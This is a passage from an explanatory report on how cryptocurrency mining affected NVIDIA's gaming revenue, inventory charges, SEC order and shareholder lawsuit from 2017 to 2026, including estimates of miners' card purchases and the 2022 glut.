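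NVIDIA also had to write down inventory. It took a charge of $57 million in the October quarter for older chips and components, and another of about $128 million in the January quarter for surplus memory, boards and other parts. Gross margin fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, but without the second charge it would have been about 60.5%. NVIDIA was therefore still earning roughly its usual margin on the products it sold, but it was selling far fewer of them and had bought too many parts.

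NVIDIA could not stop buying at once because it already had components on order. Its own inventory nearly doubled over the year, from $796 million to $1.57 billion. At the January quarter's rate of sales, that was enough for 143 days, compared with 65 days a year earlier. NVIDIA cut its outstanding purchase commitments from $1.56 billion to $912 million during the quarter, but its inventory still grew by about $150 million as parts kept arriving.

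### How much of the fall came from mining

Total revenue fell by $976 million between the October and January quarters, more than three times what CMP had brought in at its peak. Mining contributed to the fall mainly through the unsold gaming cards, since CMP sales had already disappeared by the summer. But NVIDIA named several other causes, some of which clearly had nothing to do with mining.

NVIDIA said in January that the channel was clearing about as planned and that the new shortfall came from elsewhere. It blamed disappointing sales of high-end Turing cards, data center customers putting off purchases, and a weaker economy, particularly in China. If that is right, the glut explains most of the $700 million gap between the $3.4 billion analysts had expected and NVIDIA's November forecast, and the other causes explain the $500 million by which revenue missed that forecast. By this rough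 estimate, mining would account for a little under 60% of the total shortfall, although the analysts' estimate may have been too high.

Some of the other causes have good support. Pressman noted that Apple, Intel and other technology companies had also recently reported disappointing results, so NVIDIA probably did not invent the economic slowdown to excuse its own mistakes. Data Center revenue fell by $113 million, or 14%, which a surplus of gaming cards cannot explain. Gaming revenue also included chips for consoles such as the Nintendo Switch. NVIDIA's reporting lines suggest that console chips account for about $170 million of the $810 million drop in gaming, and PC graphics cards for the other $640 million. In the *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, Kress did not include console chips in her three reasons for the gaming decline, although the company's written commentary mentioned them.

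The slow sales of Turing cards are harder to separate from mining. Kress said that too few games used the new features at launch, and NVIDIA thought some customers were waiting for lower prices. Huang defended the prices but said the company had lacked enough Turing chips to make a mid-range card, the RTX 2060, until January, according to The Next Platform. Until then, gamers with a moderate budget had no new card to buy. Those willing to pay more could choose between a Turing card and a leftover Pascal card, which overstocked shops had a reason to discount. Used cards from miners who had quit may have added to the competition. The glut of mid-range Pascal cards also gave NVIDIA a reason to delay their replacement, regardless of how many Turing chips it had.

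In its 2019 Annual Review, NVIDIA said that mining demand "and its after-effects" had distorted trends in gaming revenue, and it listed China and Turing alongside mining as reasons for shipping too many cards. Mining was probably the largest single cause of the fall, but the evidence does not show that it caused the whole $976 million.

### The recovery

The collapse barely shows in the annual figures. Revenue for the fiscal year to January 2019 rose 21% to a record $11.72 billion, and gaming revenue rose 13%, because three strong quarters outweighed one terrible one. NVIDIA could also afford the write-downs, since it had $7.4 billion in cash and securities and only $2 billion of debt.

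Revenue did not recover once the channel had cleared. Kress expected channel inventory to return to normal in the quarter to April 2019, but revenue that quarter was $2,220 million, almost unchanged from the previous quarter and 31% below a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-Q* (2019). The drop from a year earlier looks steep because that quarter had included gaming cards bought by miners, cards that went to refill the channel, and $289 million of CMP sales. Much of that revenue was unlikely to return without another mining boom.

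Sales then grew to $2.58 billion in the quarter to July 2019 and $3.01 billion in the quarter to October. In the results NVIDIA (2019) published that November, Huang credited gaming and demand from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. In February 2019, the company had forecast that revenue for the fiscal year would be "flat to down slightly". TechPowerUp reported that revenue fell 7% to $10.92 billion and earnings per share fell 32%, even though Data Center revenue set a record. In the three months to January 2020, NVIDIA's revenue was about $3.11 billion, 3% below the quarterly record it had set 21 months earlier.

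## How much of the gaming revenue came from miners

NVIDIA attributed about $600 million of revenue to miners during the 2017–18 boom, all of it from CMP, the processors it sold for mining. Miners also bought GeForce gaming cards, and outside estimates that include those cards are about three times as high. Investors cared about the difference because sales to gamers were more likely to last than sales to miners. The court dispute over it lasted eight years.

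### Why NVIDIA could not count miners' cards

Most GeForce chips reached users through card makers and shops, after NVIDIA had recorded them as gaming revenue. Shops had no reason to ask what a card was for, and some buyers wanted one for both gaming and mining. In August 2018 Huang told analysts that gamers could mine while they slept, so it was "kind of hard to say" why they had bought their cards.

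NVIDIA had some information about its final customers. In the complaint reprinted by the Supreme Court, investors alleged that NVIDIA paid card makers for data on their sales. They also quoted Huang as telling analysts in 2015 that the company monitored sales out of the channel "literally every day". A former account manager in China described orders of 50,000 or 100,000 cards at a time, which cannot have come from gamers.

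NVIDIA also bundled its cards with GeForce Experience, a program that reported how owners used them. In early 2017 Kress said this let the company check whether people were using its gaming products for games. But a mining farm had little reason to install a program meant for gamers, so the data probably missed many of the largest buyers, and NVIDIA could only estimate how many cards miners bought.

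### The outside estimates

NVIDIA's reported mining revenue is usually given as $602 million, the sum of its quarterly CMP sales from May 2017 to July 2018. That may be slightly too high, because the first three quarters add up to $295 million, but NVIDIA's total for that fiscal year was $273 million.

In January 2019 RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, estimated that NVIDIA had earned $1.95 billion from mining between February 2017 and July 2018. Investors suing the company then hired Prysm Group, an economic consultancy that specializes in blockchains. Prysm estimated that NVIDIA had earned $1.728 billion from mining in the 15 months from May 2017.

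| Three months to | CMP sales | Prysm's estimate of all mining revenue | Difference, from gaming cards | Difference as share of gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $150m | $349m | $199m | 17% |
| October 2017 | $70m | $299m | $229m | 15% |
| January 2018 | $75m | $541m | $466m | 27% |
| April 2018 | $289m | $364m | $75m | 4% |
| July 2018 | $18m | $175m | $157m | 9% |
| Total | $602m | $1,728m | $1,126m | 14% |

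On these figures, miners never accounted for most of NVIDIA's gaming revenue. The estimate for the quarter to April 2018 is close to The Next Platform's figure of up to $350 million.

The quarterly split is less reliable than the total. Prysm dated sales by when the mining networks grew, but NVIDIA recorded them when it shipped the chips, which could be months before a miner switched on the finished card. NVIDIA may therefore have recorded some of the revenue in the last two rows during the previous winter.

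### How Prysm's method works

Mining networks publish enough data for anyone to estimate how many guesses per second their computers make. Prysm used this to work backward to the number of cards. Fletcher and Sanchez (2023), in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, the opposing opinions of two appeals court judges, describe the method in some detail. It comes to

mining revenue = (growth in guesses per second ÷ guesses per second of one card) × NVIDIA's share × NVIDIA's revenue per card

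Prysm took the three most popular coins mined with GPUs and compared each network's peak computing power in one quarter with its peak in the next. It then calculated that supplying the increase would take at least 16.9 million GeForce GTX 1060s, a popular mid-range card.

Next it assumed that NVIDIA had made 69% of the cards and AMD the rest, which gives NVIDIA about 11.7 million. It estimated the revenue per card by deducting 33% from the recommended retail price. Dividing $1.728 billion by 11.7 million cards gives about $148 each, which implies a retail price of about $221. That is consistent with the GTX 1060, which launched at $199 to $249 depending on its memory.

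### Testing the assumptions

The estimate is proportional to NVIDIA's market share. The 69% figure came from Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics industry, and covered only two quarters. Fletcher dated them to between August 2016 and January 2017, before the boom, while Sanchez placed them in 2017. Jon Peddie Research used a proprietary model, so nobody reading the complaint could check the figure. An earlier version of the investors' complaint used a different source for the share, and Sanchez noted that Prysm's revenue estimate stayed exactly the same when the investors replaced that source.

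Other evidence suggests that 69% was plausible. RBC used 75%, and an internal NVIDIA presentation put the company's share in China above 70%. CMP sales alone could account for all of NVIDIA's mining revenue only if its share were 24% or lower.

The price deduction is more doubtful. Fletcher thought 33% was cautious because shops usually marked cards up by less than 10%. But NVIDIA mostly sold chips to card makers, so the 33% also has to cover the circuit board, the cooler and the card makers' profit. If NVIDIA received only half of the retail price, Prysm's total falls by a quarter.

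Prysm also assumed that all the additional computing power came from newly bought GPUs. Gamers could start mining with cards they already owned, miners could switch from smaller coins, and specialized Ethereum machines went on sale in 2018. All of these would add computing power without earning NVIDIA anything.

Some of Prysm's other choices lowered the estimate. It compared one peak with the next, which leaves out cards that miners bought to replace broken ones, and it counted only three coins. It also assumed that everyone bought a cheap card. A card that costs 50% more but makes only 30% more guesses would bring in about 15% more revenue for the same growth in the network.

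| Change to Prysm's assumptions | All mining revenue | From gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73bn | $1.13bn |
| NVIDIA's share is 75% | $1.88bn | $1.28bn |
| NVIDIA's share is 50% | $1.25bn | $0.65bn |
| NVIDIA receives 50% of the retail price | $1.29bn | $0.69bn |
| A fifth of the growth needed no new GPUs | $1.38bn | $0.78bn |
| All three of the reductions above | $0.75bn | $0.15bn |

Fletcher was impressed that RBC and Prysm agreed so closely. RBC's estimate exceeded reported CMP sales by $1.35 billion over 18 months. Fletcher cut this by a sixth to match Prysm's 15 months and got $1.125 billion, against Prysm's $1.126 billion. That adjustment assumes that miners bought as much from February to April 2017, before most of ether's rise, as in an average later quarter. If they bought very little in those months, RBC's figure for the shared period is about 20% higher than Prysm's.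 RBC's higher estimate of NVIDIA's market share would explain much of that gap. The complaint did not explain how RBC reached its figures, so the two estimates may agree partly because they share assumptions.

A better check is a September 2017 presentation in which NVIDIA's sales team in China estimated that Chinese miners had bought 1.5 million GeForce cards since January. At $150 each, the price investors assumed, this comes to $225 million from China alone, before the biggest rise in ether. The estimate includes about 800,000 cards bought in the three months to July, worth $120 million at the same price. Prysm's worldwide figure of $199 million for that quarter looks reasonable in comparison.

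The complaint also contains a much higher estimate, which deserves less trust. It alleges that a former marketing executive from NVIDIA's European division saw data showing that over 60% of GeForce sales went to miners. That would mean roughly $4 billion over the five quarters, more than three times Prysm's figure. Only one of the complaint's five witnesses fits the description of this executive, and a man who identified himself as that witness later swore that he had not made several of the statements attributed to him.

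Miners probably spent at least several hundred million dollars on NVIDIA's gaming products, and $1.1 billion is plausible. The public evidence doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

### The regulator's order of May 2022

The SEC's case concerned growth in gaming revenue, so it did not need an exact figure for the share that came from miners. US companies must explain material changes in their results in each quarterly report and identify any significant part of their income that may not represent their ongoing business. In its reports of August 23 and November 21, 2017, NVIDIA named mining as a significant part of the sales category that included CMP, but did not mention it as a reason for the growth in gaming.

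If miners had bought few cards a year earlier, Prysm's estimates imply that gaming revenue without sales to miners would have grown by about 26% instead of 52% in the quarter to July 2017, and by about 7% instead of 25% in the next quarter. On Prysm's figures, miners accounted for 17% of gaming revenue in the July quarter and about half of its growth. Fletcher's opinion at one point mistakenly gives about half as their share of revenue.

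The SEC accepted that NVIDIA could not track which gaming GPUs went to miners. But it found that employees had estimated these sales, using various assumptions, and that their estimates indicated mining was a significant factor in gaming's growth. NVIDIA discussed mining's effect on another part of its business but not on gaming, which gave the impression that gaming was largely unaffected. The SEC also found that the company lacked adequate procedures for getting such information into its reports.

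NVIDIA agreed to pay $5.5 million, about five hours' revenue at its fiscal 2018 rate, without admitting or denying the findings. One of the laws involved prohibits misleading investors when selling securities, even through negligence, so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at NVIDIA meant to deceive them. Its order does not accuse Huang or Kress of doing so.

### The shareholder suit

Investors who sued NVIDIA for fraud in December 2018 had a harder task. A 1995 law meant to discourage weak cases required them to set out specific facts showing that the company's statements were false, and facts strongly suggesting that the speakers knew this or were deliberately reckless. They had to do this before they could demand NVIDIA's internal documents.

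The lead investors were Öhman Fonder, a Swedish fund manager, and PGB, a Dutch pension fund. Judge Haywood Gilliam dismissed their complaint in March 2020, partly because they had not explained Prysm's assumptions well enough. He dismissed an amended version a year later because they had not linked the contents of any internal data to particular statements by the executives.

In August 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the case by two votes to one. It let the claims against NVIDIA and Huang proceed but not those against Kress and Jeff Fisher, the head of gaming. NVIDIA appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments and then dismissed the appeal on December 11, 2024 as "improvidently granted", meaning that it should not have taken the case. The Court did not rule on the questions the case raised, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stood.

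### Can an outside estimate show what an executive knew?

In August 2017 Huang told analysts that NVIDIA served "the large majority" of miners' demand with CMP. This was false on Prysm's figures, which put CMP at only 43% of mining revenue in the quarter he was discussing. But if NVIDIA had half the market and received half of the retail price, CMP's share was about 79% and Huang was right.

Investors also had to show that Huang knew the statement was false. Their best witness was a former product director who had met him every month. The director described Huang as a micromanager who reviewed sales data in detail, and said he had talked about miners' preference for GeForce cards at two meetings in 2017. Huang also had managers send him weekly reports on their markets. Fletcher reasoned that if miners had bought more than $1 billion of gaming cards, the data Huang studied would have shown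 it. He wrote that a chief executive who did not know the source of so much revenue "is unlikely to exist".

Sanchez objected that nobody had described what the data showed. The product director left NVIDIA in May 2017, the month it launched CMP, so he could not know how miners' purchases changed afterward. The account manager in China was five levels below Huang, and investors did not allege that he had opened the global sales database. In an earlier fraud case against Oracle, the investors' expert had examined customers' billing records, but Prysm had seen no internal NVIDIA information.

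The judges also disagreed about the Chinese sales team's figures. In July 2017 Chinese miners bought about 272,000 CMPs and 100,000 GeForce cards, giving CMP 73% of the sales. Sanchez thought this supported Huang. Fletcher replied that GeForce was well ahead over the four months from April, and he doubted that July marked the start of a trend. NVIDIA's results give him some support, because CMP sales fell from $150 million to $70 million in the following quarter while the networks kept growing. Neither judge could point to evidence that Huang had seen the presentation.

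NVIDIA (2024) told the Supreme Court that expert opinion cannot replace specific facts, and that investors who rely on internal documents must say what is in them. The Washington Legal Foundation and its business allies warned that the Ninth Circuit had given investors a "playbook" for avoiding the 1995 law (WLF, 2024). They said a company whose shares fall could face a costly lawsuit whenever a hired expert disagreed with its figures. Fletcher had written that the 1995 law does not require experts to rely on internal data or witnesses, and that requiring this before investors could obtain a company's files would be an undue burden.

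Prysm's estimate is decent evidence that miners bought a lot of gaming cards, but it isn't evidence of what Huang had read. Investors also needed to show that NVIDIA had measured those purchases and that the results had reached him. The SEC's order supports the first point, since the SEC found that employees had made such estimates, but it doesn't settle whether Huang saw them. Fletcher only had to decide whether to allow a search of NVIDIA's files. His inference was reasonable enough to justify one, but it would have been weak proof at a trial.

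### The settlement

On March 25, 2026, Gilliam allowed the investors to sue as a class. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026), also criticized them for misquoting Huang. On the August 2017 call, Huang started to say "vast" but corrected himself to "the large majority", and he added that small miners still bought GeForce cards "here and there". The investors kept quoting him as saying "vast … majority", and Fletcher's opinion had repeated their version.

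NVIDIA argued that the disputed statements had not affected its share price. Its expert found no statistically significant rise after seven of the nine statements, and said that the other two had repeated public information. Gilliam found much of this persuasive, but it did not rebut the investors' theory that the statements had kept the price from falling. Under that theory, the price would fall only when the truth emerged. The shares fell 28.5% over two trading days in November 2018. Bloomberg Law's *NVIDIA Investors Gain Class Status in Crypto Mining Suit* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had failed to show that its statements had no effect on the price.

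The Ninth Circuit refused to hear another appeal in May 2026. In September a mediator proposed that NVIDIA pay $290 million, and both sides accepted within three days, according to *In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a summary by the investors' law firm, BLB&G. They signed the agreement on November 24. Faisal (2026) reported in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* that NVIDIA denies wrongdoing and that its insurers will pay most of the money. The court has scheduled a preliminary approval hearing for February 4, 2027.

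Because of the payment, no jury will decide what Huang knew. The amount is less than 1% of the roughly $35 billion in market value that NVIDIA lost over those two days in 2018. Investors could claim only for shares bought in a certain period and for the part of the fall that the statements had caused, so the small percentage doesn't mean the case was weak.

### What an investor could have known in 2017

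A careful investor in 2017 had good reason to suspect that miners were increasing gaming revenue. AMD had a similar boom in 2013, when Bitcoin miners bought its cards, and its sales suffered after the price of Bitcoin fell by more than 70%. Ether's price and the growth of its network were public. In November 2017 Kress said that GeForce cards had met part of the demand from miners, though she called the amount "difficult to quantify".

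An investor could have made a rough version of Prysm's calculation. If NVIDIA's share of mining cards was between 40% and 75%, and it received between half and two-thirds of the retail price, the network growth that Prysm measured in the quarter to October 2017 would imply mining revenue of $130 million to $325 million. Subtracting $70 million of CMP sales leaves $60 million to $255 million of gaming revenue from miners. Without them, gaming revenue would have grown by about 5% to 20%. An investor could therefore tell that mining mattered, but not whether the underlying gaming business was growing quickly or barely at all.

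NVIDIA's public statements suggested the low end of that range. Later in November, Kress said there was probably "some residual amount or small amount" of mining demand in gaming, and that CMP accounted for most of the mining demand. Analysts were already treating the CMP figure as the total. In August, the investment bank Oppenheimer had estimated mining sales at about $150 million for the quarter and mentioned no additional mining sales in gaming.

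Investors could not see the employees' estimates, the sales reports from China or the size of the orders that card makers were receiving. NVIDIA first identified mining as a significant factor in the growth of its gaming business in its annual report of February 28, 2018, the month after ether's price peaked.

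## The second mining boom and what mining left behind, 2020 to 2022

Miners bought few new graphics cards in the two years after the crash of 2018. They started buying again in late 2020, when the pandemic was keeping people at home and chip factories could not keep up with orders. For about 18 months, NVIDIA could sell almost every gaming card its suppliers made. Its gaming revenue then fell by more than half in two quarters.

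### Gamers and miners compete for cards

NVIDIA released its RTX 30 series of gaming cards in the fall of 2020. In NVIDIA's *Q1 FY2023 Earnings Call*, Kress called it the company's best gaming product cycle ever, and cited an estimate by the research firm Newzoo that PC gaming had gained 100 million players in two years. Meanwhile, the price of ether rose from about $130 at the start of 2020 to more than $4,800 in November 2021.

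Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* cites Jon Peddie Research data showing that buyers took 49 million desktop GPUs in 2021, the most in four years. The shortage therefore did not come from a fall in output. According to the same data, buyers paid $1,056 on average, about double the price of a high-end card in the third quarter of 2019. The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* found that the RTX 3080, which listed at $699, had sold for as much as $2,400.

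The $15 billion that miners spent equals 29% of the $51.8 billion that all buyers paid for desktop GPUs in 2021. Gamers and other users therefore probably bought most of the cards, but miners could still raise the price a lot. If 100 gamers want 100 cards and miners buy 29 of them, the price has to rise until 29 gamers decide not to buy.

### How closely card prices followed ether

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, compared daily changes in the price of ether with those of four NVIDIA cards on StockX, a resale site for unused goods. In his model, competition pushes a card's price up to the amount it can earn:

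card price = ether earned per guess × guesses over the investment period × ether price

If miners set a card's price, it should rise by 1% when the price of ether rises by 1%. The card's price should not respond to ether if gamers value the card enough to outbid miners.

From June to September 2021, a 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a 0.22% rise in the price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise in that of the RTX 3060 Ti, the two cards that gave miners the most computing power per dollar. Wilson found no significant link for the RTX 3070 or the RTX 3090. He had predicted this pattern, but the effect is only about a fifth of what the model implies, and ether explained just 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. The estimates are also so imprecise that the difference between the two pairs of cards could be due to chance.

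A weak daily response makes sense, because miners don't expect every jump in ether's price to last and cards keep some value to gamers regardless of that price. The link looks stronger over longer periods. The Economist found that secondhand card prices moved nearly in lockstep with ether, and Windows Central's *Ether prices continue to fall as affordable graphics card prospects improve* reported that NVIDIA and AMD cards in Germany became cheaper as ether fell in 2021. But pandemic gaming and the chip shortage also affected card prices, so ether probably doesn't explain all of these movements.

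### Slower gaming cards and a new CMP line

In February 2021 NVIDIA tried again to separate miners from gamers. Wuebbling (2021) announced on the company's blog, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that software for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. NVIDIA also launched a line of mining cards called CMP, which had no display outputs. Wuebbling said these cards did not meet the specifications for GeForce cards and so would not reduce the supply for gamers. In May NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti*.

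Mining was still profitable on a card slowed to half speed. According to Wilson's data, an RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day from mining in early September 2021 and resold for an average of $1,661 that summer. The card drew 224 watts while mining, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs $0.54 a day. The table below assumes that a slower card uses the same amount of power.

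| RTX 3080 | Full speed | 70% speed | 50% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit per day | $11.21 | $7.69 | $5.34 |
| Days to earn back $699 (list price) | 62 | 91 | 131 |
| Days to earn back $1,661 (resale price) | 148 | 216 | 311 |
| Most a miner can pay and earn it back in 150 days | $1,682 | $1,153 | $801 |

It still made sense for miners to buy a half-speed card at list price, but the limit cut what they could afford to bid by more than half. If a gamer will pay $900 for an RTX 3080 and a miner wants to earn back the price in 150 days, the miner will outbid the gamer for a full-speed card but not for a half-speed one.

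The limits did matter to miners for a time. Notebookcheck reported that older cards without them often sold for a premium. But NVIDIA undermined the limits within weeks. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the company had left part of the restriction out of a driver for software developers. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but anyone with a copy could keep using it. The mistake mainly helped small miners, because the driver ran on Windows and industrial miners preferred Linux. Other checks still worked, including one for the narrow connections between card and computer that are common in mining machines.

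NiceHash, a mining software company, then found ways around the limits. It restored 70% of full speed in August 2021 and all of it in May 2022 on every limited model but two, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that those two later reached 90%. By then the workaround mattered much less. Card prices had been falling since at least the start of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022).

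NVIDIA's limits therefore slowed mining on new cards by at least 30% for most miners until the boom was nearly over. It is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers as a result. The RTX 3080 still resold for 238% of its list price in the summer of 2021, although many of the cards in circulation were older ones without the limit.

CMP remained a small business. It brought in $550 million in the fiscal year to January 30, 2022, or 2% of NVIDIA's revenue, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*. Sales peaked at $266 million in the three months to August 1, 2021, and fell to $105 million and $24 million in the next two quarters, even though ether reached its record price during those two quarters.

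Miners had good reasons to prefer gaming cards. In AnandTech's comparison, the 90HX, the fastest of the four CMP models NVIDIA announced in February 2021, made 86 million guesses a second with 320 watts, while the RTX 3080 made 98 million with 224. The comparison may be a little unfair, since the CMP figures came from NVIDIA and the gaming figures from a site for miners, who often adjust their cards to save power. Miners also could not sell a CMP card to a gamer afterward, because it could not drive a screen. This helped NVIDIA, which did not want used mining cards competing with its new gaming products.

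### The Merge

In September 2022 Ethereum replaced proof of work with proof of stake, a change called the Merge that ended mining on its network. People who want to add blocks now deposit ether, and the network picks among them at random, with better odds for those who deposit more. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose part of their deposit. Extra computing power no longer earned extra coins, so miners' graphics cards immediately became useless for Ethereum.

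Ethereum's developers had announced the change long before but repeatedly postponed it. In December 2021 they expected it in the first half of 2022, as Wilson noted. An expected end to mining affects purchases well before it happens. In the example above, a miner who paid $1,661 for a full-speed RTX 3080 needed 148 days to earn the money back. If he expected mining to end in 120 days, he would buy the card only if he thought he could resell it for at least $316. A CMP card had little resale value, which may be one reason CMP sales collapsed so early. The prospect of the Merge may also explain why card prices became less sensitive to the price of ether. When Wilson extended his data to December 2021, the RTX 3080's response to a 1% rise in ether's price shrank to 0.15%, and the RTX 3060 Ti's was no longer significant.

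Miners could not simply move to another coin. Mining Bitcoin required ASICs, and Ethereum had accounted for most GPU mining, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum*. Other coins could still be mined with GPUs, but their total rewards were worth much less, and more miners would not increase that total.

Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) cites an estimate that Ethereum used 23 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $6.3 million a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If all the other coins together paid miners $1 million a day, that would cover the power bills of only about a sixth of Ethereum's machines, even if everyone already mining those coins quit. Miners with very cheap electricity might have carried on, but most had to switch off their cards or sell them.

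### The glut of 2022

Resale prices began falling months before NVIDIA's sales did. Fortune (2022) reported that an index of GPU prices fell 40% between December and April, and that prices fell another 15% on average in May as miners sold off their cards. In April, CoinDesk calculated in *GPUs Get Cheaper as Ethereum's Switch to Proof-of-Stake Gets Closer* (2022) that eBay asking prices for popular models had dropped 37% since May 2021, when China renewed its crackdown on mining.

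Yet NVIDIA's gaming revenue set a record in the three months to May 1, 2022. Resellers had been collecting much of the difference between the list price and what buyers would pay, so falling prices probably hurt them first. The resale price of an RTX 3080 had to fall 58% from $1,661 to reach the list price of a new one. Until then, shops could still sell new cards at list price to people who had been waiting for one.

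On August 8, NVIDIA (2022) warned that revenue for the three months to July would be about $6.70 billion, 17% less than the $8.10 billion it had forecast in May. Gaming revenue had fallen 44% from the previous quarter, and it fell another 23% the following quarter.

| Three months ended | Total revenue | Gaming revenue | Data Center revenue | Gross margin | NVIDIA's own inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
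| January 30, 2022 | $7.64bn | $3.42bn | $3.26bn | 65.4% | $2.61bn |
| May 1, 2022 | $8.29bn | $3.62bn | $3.75bn | 65.5% | $3.16bn |
| July 31, 2022 | $6.70bn | $2.04bn | $3.81bn | 43.5% | $3.89bn |
| October 30, 2022 | $5.93bn | $1.57bn | $3.83bn | 53.6% | $4.45bn |
| January 29, 2023 | $6.05bn | $1.83bn | $3.62bn | 63.3% | $5.16bn |

NVIDIA took a $1.34 billion charge in the July quarter, which accounts for about 20 of the 22 percentage points that gross margin fell. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* breaks the charge down into $122 million for warranty claims and $1.22 billion for inventory and related costs. More than half of the $1.22 billion was for goods NVIDIA had promised to buy but did not yet have, and for penalties such as cancellation fees. During the shortage, the company had raised its supply commitments from $2.54 billion in January 2021 to $9.59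 billion in May 2022, mainly because suppliers needed orders further in advance. Inventory charges for the full fiscal year totaled $2.17 billion, according to a summary of NVIDIA's annual report by Game Industry Library.

The fall looks much like the one in 2018. Distributors had too many cards, and NVIDIA was about to release a new generation. It again cut shipments and paid distributors to lower their prices. According to TechPowerUp, Huang said the company's forecasts of sales to users had fallen significantly during the quarter. Still, Kress said on the August call (NVIDIA's *Earnings Call Transcript*) that sales of GeForce products to users were over 70% higher than before the pandemic.

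NVIDIA blamed most of the decline on the economy and said it could not work out how much came from mining. The Merge cannot have started the fall, because it came six weeks after the July quarter ended, although miners knew it was coming and the price of ether had already crashed. There is also good evidence that much of the fall had nothing to do with mining. Revenue from professional visualization, mostly graphics cards for designers' and engineers' workstations, dropped from $622 million in the quarter to May to $200 million in the quarter to October, according to NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2022). This 68% fall was steeper than gaming's 57%, and miners were not important customers for workstation cards. The inventory charge covered both data center and gaming products, and NVIDIA did not say how much belonged to each. Mining made the gaming glut worse, but the end of the pandemic boom could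 have caused a bad glut by itself.

### How much the Data Center business helped

Data Center revenue made up 45% of NVIDIA's total in the quarter to May 2022, compared with about 25% just before the 2018 slump, but this larger share did little to soften the initial drop. Total revenue fell 28% over two quarters in 2022, against 31% in one quarter in the earlier slump. Gaming was a smaller part of the company in 2022 but fell further, so its decline took about 25% off total quarterly revenue both times.

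The main difference was that Data Center revenue held steady in 2022, whereas it had fallen by 14% in 2018. But part of the July quarter's revenue came from $287 million of orders that NVIDIA persuaded customers to take early by giving them longer to pay, although supply problems delayed some other orders.

The benefit is much clearer over a full year, because most of the growth in data center revenue came before gaming revenue collapsed. NVIDIA (2023) reported that Data Center revenue rose by $4.4 billion, or 41%, to $15.01 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023. This more than made up for a $3.4 billion fall in gaming revenue, and total revenue was flat at $26.97 billion. After the first mining boom, annual revenue had fallen by 7%.

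NVIDIA's operating income fell 58% to $4.22 billion, partly because of a $1.35 billion charge for its failed attempt to buy Arm, a chip designer. Without that charge, operating income would still have fallen 44%.

### Did mining pay for the AI business?

A generous estimate suggests that miners did not pay for NVIDIA's AI products, although mining brought the company billions of dollars while it was developing them. Miners' $15 billion of spending was equal to 29% of desktop GPU sales in 2021. If they also accounted for 29% of NVIDIA's $12.46 billion of gaming revenue that fiscal year, they brought in about $3.6 billion. Adding CMP raises the total to $4.2 billion. At NVIDIA's gross margin of about 65%, that revenue would have produced a gross profit of $2.7 billion.

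NVIDIA spent $8.7 billion on research in the 18 months to July 2022, so profit from mining could have covered about 31% of that. Mining's true contribution was probably much smaller. NVIDIA's gaming revenue includes laptop and console chips, which had little appeal to miners. More importantly, cards were so scarce that gamers would have bought many of the ones that went to miners, and NVIDIA would have earned most of that profit anyway. Part of the 2022 inventory charge should also be subtracted from mining's contribution.

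NVIDIA had plenty of money for research. It had $21.2 billion in cash and securities in January 2022, and over the next year it spent $10.0 billion buying back shares, according to NVIDIA (2023). It also raised research spending by 39% that year, to $7.34 billion, even though mining income was disappearing. Without the mining boom, NVIDIA could have kept the same research budget and bought back fewer shares.

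The timing of NVIDIA's most important AI acquisition also doesn't fit this theory. In March 2019 NVIDIA agreed to pay about $7 billion for Mellanox, whose networking equipment lets many servers work together on one task. Huang later said that Mellanox had "expanded our footprint across the data center", as TechPowerUp reported. NVIDIA completed the purchase in April 2020, before the second mining boom began. The first boom could have helped fund it, but Prysm's estimate of $1.73 billion in mining revenue implies a gross profit of only about $1 billion, or 15% of the price. NVIDIA had $7.4 billion in cash and securities two months before the deal, so it could have bought Mellanox without the mining profit, perhaps with some borrowing.

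AMD also sold cards to miners in the same booms. Prysm assumed that AMD had made 31% of the cards that miners bought in 2017 and 2018. If AMD earned as much per card as NVIDIA, it earned nearly $800 million from those sales, which would have been a lot of money for the smaller company. In January 2018 Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts for both companies but warned that sustainability was a long-term issue "especially for AMD", as Fortune (2018) reported.

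AMD came out of these booms with a much weaker position in AI than NVIDIA. In an article on CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, Runtime quotes the view that far more developers know how to build on NVIDIA's chips than on AMD's. NVIDIA had been building that advantage with CUDA for a decade before ether mining mattered to its sales.

The comparison has limits, since AMD had less money to begin with and also had to develop CPUs to compete with Intel. It shows that selling to miners was not enough to produce a leading AI business, but it does not show that the money was useless to NVIDIA. The case that ordinary gamers financed NVIDIA's move into AI is much stronger, because they bought its cards throughout the years when CUDA earned little.

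### Miners who became AI landlords

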